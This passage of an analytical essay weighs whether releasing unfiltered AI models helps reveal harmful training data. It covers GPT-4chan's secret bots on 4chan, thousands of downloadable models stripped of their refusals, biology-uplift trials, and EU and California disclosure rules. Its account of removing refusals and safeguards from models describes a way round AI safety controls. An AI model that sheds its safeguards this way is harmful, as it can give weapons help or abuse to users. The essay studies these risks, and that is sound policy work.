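On June 3 Kilcher explained the project in a video and put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The model's documentation strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022). Hugging Face restricted access and then removed it. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

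### The condemnation and the defense

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people without their consent. She pointed out that the forum had many underage users, as well as members of the groups the bots insulted. On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment. It had 360 signatures by July 5, according to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022). The signers included Papasavva and Zannettou, who had helped create the archive.

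The leading critics objected to the secret bots, not to the model's existence. Oakden-Rayner wrote that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves," and Liang said there were good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text. Many critics also objected to the open release. Kurenkov points out that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for a copy of the model, as he did with his records of the bots' conversations.

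Kilcher called the project a prank and said that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language. He asked for one concrete instance of harm, or even a likely one that people could not already cause with GPT-J or an older model. Some commentators took his side. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* complained that a letter against a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour."

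Kurenkov replied that a lack of proven harm a few days after a release means very little. Another critic compared Kilcher to a polluter who asks for the name of someone with lung cancer. The comparison is fair because harm spread thinly over many readers is hard to trace to one source, but for the same reason, nobody measured it. The critics gave good reasons to expect harm but no evidence of how much the bots added to a board already full of abuse.

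Kilcher also claimed a research result because GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version, all these models did worse than random guessing, so Kurenkov suspects that GPT-4chan had forgotten some misconceptions and answered more randomly. Vee still considers the result a legitimate contribution because it suggests that the test is poor, though a flaw in the test is not evidence about the training data.

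GPT-4chan revealed nothing new about the posts it learned from. Papasavva and colleagues had already scored them for toxicity with Google's Perspective, and 37% scored above 0.5 out of 1. Even earlier, *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of 8 million posts, had described many of the board's users as racist and hateful. Anyone could download and read the archive. According to Mellor, one person gave GPT-4chan a harmless tweet and got back a racial slur. This confirmed that the model readily produced slurs, but it didn't show whether GPT-J's original corpus contained them, since the fine-tuning could account for the result.

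### The marginal-harm argument

Kilcher's challenge to his critics is a version of a common defense of unfiltered models, which concerns marginal harm:

marginal harm = harm if the model is released − harm if it is not

Releasing an unfiltered model adds almost no harm if people can already do the same damage without it. Defenders of release can point out that hateful and dangerous material is already on the web and that base models can already be downloaded. By May 2026 people could also run models at home that never refuse a request. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story, reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped of their refusals by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The models are free and work offline, so developers can't see what people ask them.

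The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends on which model someone wants to release. Another unfiltered copy of an old model adds almost nothing when 6,000 others exist, but an unfiltered version of the world's most capable model would give people something they don't have. The argument can also justify a long series of releases that each add very little, even if together they add a lot. It is much stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

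### Hateful and extremist text

Hate speech is easy to find online, so a model that writes more of it mainly increases its volume and reach. One person used GPT-4chan to produce a tenth of the posts on a busy board. Vee points out that people normally have to go looking for the language of /pol/, but a model can produce it anywhere.

Kilcher replied that he had not released the code for his bots and that most websites require a login. Even 4chan blocked him. He has a point, because anyone flooding a site with hate speech still has to get past its defenses, and a model doesn't help much with that. Kurenkov answered that Kilcher had still done the first few steps for anyone who wanted to build such a bot, and that those steps aren't trivial for people who don't know AI. That objection was reasonable in 2022 but is weaker now that thousands of models will write abuse on request.

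A chatbot may also do harm by encouraging its user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, told NPR that the encouragement some stripped models give worries him more than the information they provide. He described a "bubbly persona" that praises a user's idea of building a bomb, and imagined its effect on someone with no other social connections. A manifesto on a website can't respond to its reader this way. A base model would be less likely to encourage a user this way than a stripped chatbot, because it hasn't been trained to be an eager assistant. The evidence so far consists of demonstrations and anecdotes, and doesn't show how often such encouragement leads anyone to act.

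### Dangerous instructions and the novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work more than the internet alone does. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 participants could use only the internet.

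In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the team combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

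The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The result shows that access to a strong chatbot didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

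The models were unfiltered only in that the researchers used them without safety classifiers, the filters that block output on dangerous topics. The models presumably kept their safety training.

### Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic said that without safeguards its Mythos 5 model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons work. To "uplift" someone here means to give them extra help. The company uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold. It judges that the model falls short of the higher one, but says this judgment is much less clear than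 it was for earlier models.

In one of its tests, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three nonspecialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

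The result is impressive, but the test was very small. Every team used Mythos 5, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measured difference, and the plans were not carried out. In a separate chemistry test, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, but Anthropic also reports arithmetic errors and weak original ideas.

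### Why both findings can be true

The trial and Anthropic's tests seem to point in opposite directions, but they measured different things:

| | Novice trial | Anthropic's expert tests |
|---|---|---|
| People | Beginners working alone | Scientists with PhDs, some paired with AI experts |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Versions of Mythos 5, from 2026 |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Plans and analysis |
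| Main result | No significant gain in finishing the core tasks | Better or faster work, as judged by experts |

The users' expertise probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 presented invented numbers as confidently as ones it had looked up, so users could tell them apart only by recalculating them. An experienced chemist can do that, but a beginner may not notice that anything is wrong, which is one explanation Hong and colleagues give for their result. Anthropic also reports that the model was more useful to users with more expertise.

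A well-resourced group also has advantages the beginners lacked, such as trained staff and time to repeat failed experiments. Faster planning helps people more when they can carry out the plan. The concern about skilled users is based on real cases. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using its models for potentially dangerous biology.

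Beginners may still be able to do harm. Anthropic's lower threshold covers people much like those in the trial, and the company treats Mythos 5 as having reached it, although it says this is hard to determine with full confidence. Mythos 5 is about a year newer than most of the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The marginal harm from dangerous instructions depends heavily on how capable the model is. According to the International AI Safety Report, cited in the NPR story, the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A stripped model of the kind people could already run in 2026 would probably add little for a beginner, and less for an expert who already had one. An unfiltered Mythos 5 would give skilled attackers something none of those models offered. Capability also matters in computer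 security. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that without safeguards, the model's skills in areas like cybersecurity could be misused to cause serious damage. If downloadable models keep catching up, withholding such a model only delays the harm, but that gives defenders time to prepare.

Releasing an unfiltered model could also help an attacker without revealing any dangerous document in its training data. Reviewers praised Mythos 5 for its knowledge of the scientific literature and its ability to combine findings from different fields, and a model could learn both from ordinary research papers.

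### Sexual abuse images

The marginal-harm argument is weakest for sexual abuse images, because an image generator can make new pictures as well as repeat what is already online. These can include pictures of a real child who appears in the training data only in ordinary family photos, or not at all. According to Michigan Public, people have used even popular chatbots with safeguards to create deepfake sexual abuse material of children. An additional picture still harms the child it shows, even though other generators that can make such pictures already exist.

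The benefit of releasing an unfiltered model is also smallest for abuse images, because generating one doesn't prove that the training data contained any, and nobody could responsibly publish it as evidence.

### People whose data is in the corpus

A model could also harm people a second time. For example, someone might get the woman's home address, which was posted in the hypothetical forum thread, removed from the web. If an unfiltered model has memorized the address, people can still extract it, and nobody can recall the copies of the model that have been downloaded. The argument that the material is already online then no longer holds, and the model is part of the reason the address is still available.

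The /pol/ archive shows how this can happen. 4chan permanently deletes old threads, usually within days, and Papasavva and colleagues describe their archive as preserving posts that people can't otherwise get. They didn't try to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that links to other services could be used to do so. They also cite earlier researchers who collected posts from the board to detect doxing, which means publishing someone's private details. The archive therefore probably includes some of those details, and GPT-4chan was trained on it. The reports on GPT-4chan don't address whether it memorized any of them.

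A wrong answer can hurt someone too. If a model invents an address for the woman, the person who lives there may be harassed in her place. Safety training also reduces this risk, because a model that declines to give out home addresses won't give out invented ones either.

For victims of sexual abuse, the harm is more direct. The matches Amazon reported were to known images of real children. A generator trained on such images might reproduce parts of them or imitate a victim's appearance. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but the harm could be severe and the victim could not undo it.

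### Children as users

In his Crimson proposal, Toth-Rohonyi acknowledged that children might get access to an openly biased chatbot. Oakden-Rayner raised the same concern about GPT-4chan. Another researcher, Anna Rogers, compared exposure to hateful text to passive smoking because its effects on mental health build up over time.

Talking to a chatbot may add to the risk a teenager faces from reading abuse and advice on self-harm on the web, because a chatbot answers questions, remembers what the user said earlier in the conversation and may agree with it. The marginal-harm argument still has some force, since teenagers can already find this material online. Michigan Public reports that some parents have accused AI chatbots of encouraging their children to hurt themselves, though the accusations are unproven and appear in a discussion of chatbots that have safeguards. When a model runs on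 a home computer, there is also no company that could check the user's age or notice a child in trouble.

### Have the existing models exposed anything?

Thousands of models that never refuse are already available, so their effect on public knowledge is a useful test of the benefit supporters expect. Michigan Public reports that people use them to make pornography, research explosives and look for help with scam calls. It also describes legitimate uses, such as computer security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for the police. None of its examples involves studying training data. This is only one news story, and use on home computers is hard to observe, so other people may be doing such work. But if they had found something important, they would have had good reason to publish it.

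Researchers have learned a little from downloadable models, such as which books some models memorized, but they already had the text they were looking for. The major discoveries of harmful content, such as the abuse images linked from LAION-5B, came from people who examined the data.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have never released unfiltered versions of their closed models, so nobody has really tested the idea on them. But developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also disclose little about their training data, and people can download their models and remove the filtering. If unfiltered output were a good way to expose hidden training data, there should be evidence of that from these models by now.

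Some people defend stripped models for reasons other than exposing harmful training data. The developer of a popular program for removing refusals told NPR that a few companies decide what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This is a serious argument about control, but like the argument from user choice, it doesn't depend on what is in the training data.

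If another stripped model would do little harm because people already have thousands, they would probably learn little from it for the same reason. This weakens the case for releasing one to expose its training data. A much more capable model could do new harm, but its greater skill in biology or computer security wouldn't make its output better evidence of what was in that data. Larger models do memorize more, so such a model might recite more passages to someone who already knew which ones to look for.

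## Can the public learn what is in the data without an unfiltered release?

The simplest alternative to an unfiltered release is to publish the corpus so that anyone can examine it. A developer that won't do this can publish a description of the corpus, or let a few outsiders test the model or inspect the data in private. Lawmakers in Europe and California have chosen descriptions.

### Models with a public corpus

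The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took this approach with Olmo 3. Besides the training data and code, Ettinger and colleagues released the training logs and copies of the models saved partway through training. The main corpus, Dolma 3, holds 9.3 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ (2025). That is more than the roughly 5.5 trillion used to pretrain the larger model, so anyone who finds a page in Dolma 3 still has to check whether it reached the final mix.

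With this material, an outsider could answer most questions about the hypothetical forum thread. They could search the data to find out whether it contains the thread and how many other pages quote the woman's address. If the thread is in the Common Crawl snapshots that Ai2 used but not in the final mix, the published code should help them find which step removed it.

Searching the data doesn't explain every output. When the software developer Simon Willison tried an Olmo model, its output falsely stated that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. Ai2's tracing tool, which matches exact phrases, returned documents unrelated to him. But he could still have searched the corpus for his own name, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

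The larger problem is that few people use Olmo. In its December newsletter, Ai2 (2025) called the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think the strongest fully open reasoning model and compared it with other downloadable models, not with the leading commercial ones. Olmo's corpus shows what one careful developer kept from the web, but OpenAI or Google may have kept quite different pages.

Publishing a corpus can also do harm. Anyone, including people who want to harass the woman in the forum thread, could search it for private details. LAION-5B's public list of links included some that led to abuse images. But partly because the list was public, the Stanford team could find the images and LAION could remove the links. A developer therefore needs to screen its data carefully before publishing it, especially any pictures.

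### The summaries that European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied since August 2, 2025, and covers free, downloadable models too. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the rule took effect.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies must fill in. The required detail depends on where the data came from:

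| Source of data | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if available, and a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether they contain text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the company crawled | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of sites, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
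| Users' data | Whether it used any, and which of its services the data came from |
| Text or images made by AI | The models that produced them |

Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Companies don't have to disclose the proportions of the mix, and they report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one corpus in it could be almost ten thousand times the size of another.

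On harmful content, companies must describe in general terms how they avoid or remove material that is illegal in the EU, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. They don't have to say how much they found or how much their filters missed. This part of the form doesn't cover hateful text that is legal, and many dangerous instructions would also fall outside it.

A reader would probably learn nothing about the forum thread from such a summary. If the company crawled the forum itself, the domain would appear only if it was among the largest sources. If the company got the thread from Common Crawl, the domain wouldn't need to appear, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset. The reader could look for the thread in Common Crawl, but would need to know which snapshots the company used.

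The Commission chose this level of detail because the law calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed, and because it wanted to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission weakened the group's proposal, which asked for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets.

### What companies have published in Europe

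Compliance was poor at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They scored the five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether an answer was complete and easy to understand. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public project, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In the part of the form about data, the company had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

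These scores measure how well a company filled in the form, not how much anyone can learn about the corpus. Bria AI, which makes an image generator, scored 87% for transparency partly because it reported using only licensed data, which it had to say very little about. The researchers also counted optional questions as mandatory, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke the law.

More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reports 39 summaries by August 7, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Some were hard to find. The average grade was about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

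The missing details are the ones an outsider would need. Most companies said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, and none named the websites it had crawled. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. In the section on illegal content, xAI didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material from the data for its Grok models. That omission doesn't show whether the data contained such material.

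The summaries are also hard to compare. According to Kieran Maynard, who collects them on his personal website, Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, so a blank can't be read as "no."

### The Commission's new powers

On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

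The office sent its first requests within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks. It dates the requests to August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24, which is consistent with Borak's report.

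Enforcement should produce more summaries, and probably fuller ones, but it is less likely to show what harmful content a corpus contains. The Commission says it will check whether companies have met the obligation to publish a summary, but not whether they used specific content. If a company's documents are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model, but a model's output is weak evidence of what the corpus contains, no matter who tests it.

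Mätzler also mentions a new whistleblower tool. An employee who knew that a company had trained on abuse images could use it to tell the regulator, and that report might reveal more than summaries would. But the public would learn of it only if the regulator or the employee disclosed it.

### California's law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state to post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the documentation includes where the data came from, when developers collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

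Personal information is the only kind of harmful content here that the law addresses directly. C4, one of the cleaner web corpora, contains millions of email addresses, so almost any developer that trains on web pages would have to disclose that its data includes personal information. That disclosure wouldn't show the woman in the forum thread whether her address is in the data. The law doesn't require developers to report how much hate speech or how many dangerous instructions they used.

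xAI objected even to this law and sued the state in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." xAI also argued that the law was too vague and violated the company's right to free speech.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. But Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he found the company had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that an appeal would follow. Developers must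 comply for now, but a higher court could still limit the law or strike it down.

### Letting a few people test the model

A developer can also give an unfiltered model, either a base model or a helpful-only one, to a small group such as vetted researchers or a government institute and let them publish what they learn. They would leave dangerous details out of their reports, so the public could learn that a model explains a weapon in dangerous detail without seeing the explanation.

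Researchers have already published findings about less guarded versions of models without releasing those versions. Hong and colleagues did this after their trial with beginners, and OpenAI did it after testing gpt-oss-120b without refusals.

Restricted testing is a good way to learn about a model's behavior. Experts can ask better questions than most members of the public, and they can test the model before its release. But even an expert can't tell from a dangerous answer where the model learned it, so access to the training data would help a great deal.

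Current proposals for outside evaluation mostly concern what models can do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers of the most advanced models publish test results, safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Developers could do all of this without letting the evaluator see the training data.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the news agency ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman had promised to match it at OpenAI. These evaluators could in principle inspect the training data, but it isn't clear that either pledge includes this. The essay is about the pace of AI development, so evaluators will presumably give priority to dangerous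 abilities.

Regulators are more involved when the data concerns private individuals. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reports that ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have changed or agreed to change how they handle personal data in training. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, will investigate X and xAI instead. It wants developers to have a legal basis for using personal data and to give people a way to exercise their rights. This could help the woman whose address is in the thread, but the report describes commitments and further monitoring and doesn't mention a search of any company's training data.

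### What an audit of the data could add

Of these arrangements, only a fully open corpus clearly gives outsiders the training data. A private audit could give a few outsiders the same access to a closed model's training data. Auditors could use the methods researchers have used on public corpora, and could also read what the filters removed. They would publish the totals and keep the material private.

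Cost is unlikely to stop a company that trains leading models from running these checks. At the rate Elazar and colleagues estimated for C4, checking a corpus a hundred times as large would cost about $44,000, plus the auditors' time and a search index.

A company might give the auditors a cleaner corpus than the one it trained the model on. If the auditors also had the unfiltered model, they could check whether it recites long passages that are missing from the data they received. One such passage would be strong evidence that the company had left something out, though finding none would prove little. This is a better use of an unfiltered model than asking the public to guess at the corpus from the model's output, and it doesn't require a public release.

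### Secrecy and trust

Companies would probably object that an audit exposes trade secrets. This is a reasonable concern about publishing a whole corpus or a detailed account of how it was assembled, because a competitor could copy the choice of sources. But a competitor would gain almost nothing from a count of harmful pages, such as a finding that 0.3% of a corpus is hateful, and auditors can sign confidentiality agreements about the rest.

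Looser rules protect secrets better but tend to produce vague answers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that current policies often fall short of their aims. The EU's form fits this criticism because a company can answer every question on it accurately without revealing how much abuse the corpus contains.

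When a company chooses its own auditors, those who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. The company can also withhold access from auditors who are strict. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself and publishing what they were allowed to see.

The EU may move in this direction for copyright. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the Commission is asking for views on independent audits, stricter record keeping and duties to disclose evidence in court. The Commission has not said which it prefers. An auditor who could search a corpus for a copyrighted novel could just as easily search it for harmful content, such as an extremist manifesto.

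However the auditors are chosen, the public would depend on their report. Other researchers could examine Stanford's findings about LAION-5B because the dataset was public, but nobody outside Amazon can check where its suspected abuse images came from. A private audit would be more trustworthy if two separate teams did it and published their methods, though it would still be less open than Olmo. An unfiltered release would only partly remove this dependence, because anyone could check what the model writes but hardly anyone could check the data it was trained on.

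The table compares these options. The independent data audit is a proposal, and the embedded evaluators' access is still uncertain.

| Option | Evidence about the corpus | Evidence about the model's behavior | Who can check it | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unfiltered release | Weak, except for long exact matches | Strong | Anyone able to run the model | High for a leading model, low for one more copy of an old one |
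| Fully open corpus and model | Nearly complete | Strong, but only for that model | Anyone | Moderate, since private data and harmful text become searchable |
| EU summary | Main sources in outline, with no amounts of harmful content | None | Anyone can read it, and the Commission can ask for more | Very low |
| California disclosure | Sources in outline, and whether there is personal data | None | Anyone can read it, but few can verify it | Very low |
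| Restricted tests of an unfiltered model | Weak | Strong | The chosen testers | Low, unless the model leaks |
| Embedded evaluators | None unless they can inspect the data | Potentially strong | The evaluators | Low |
| Independent data audit | Strong | Little, unless auditors also get the model | The auditors | Low, unless the data leaks |
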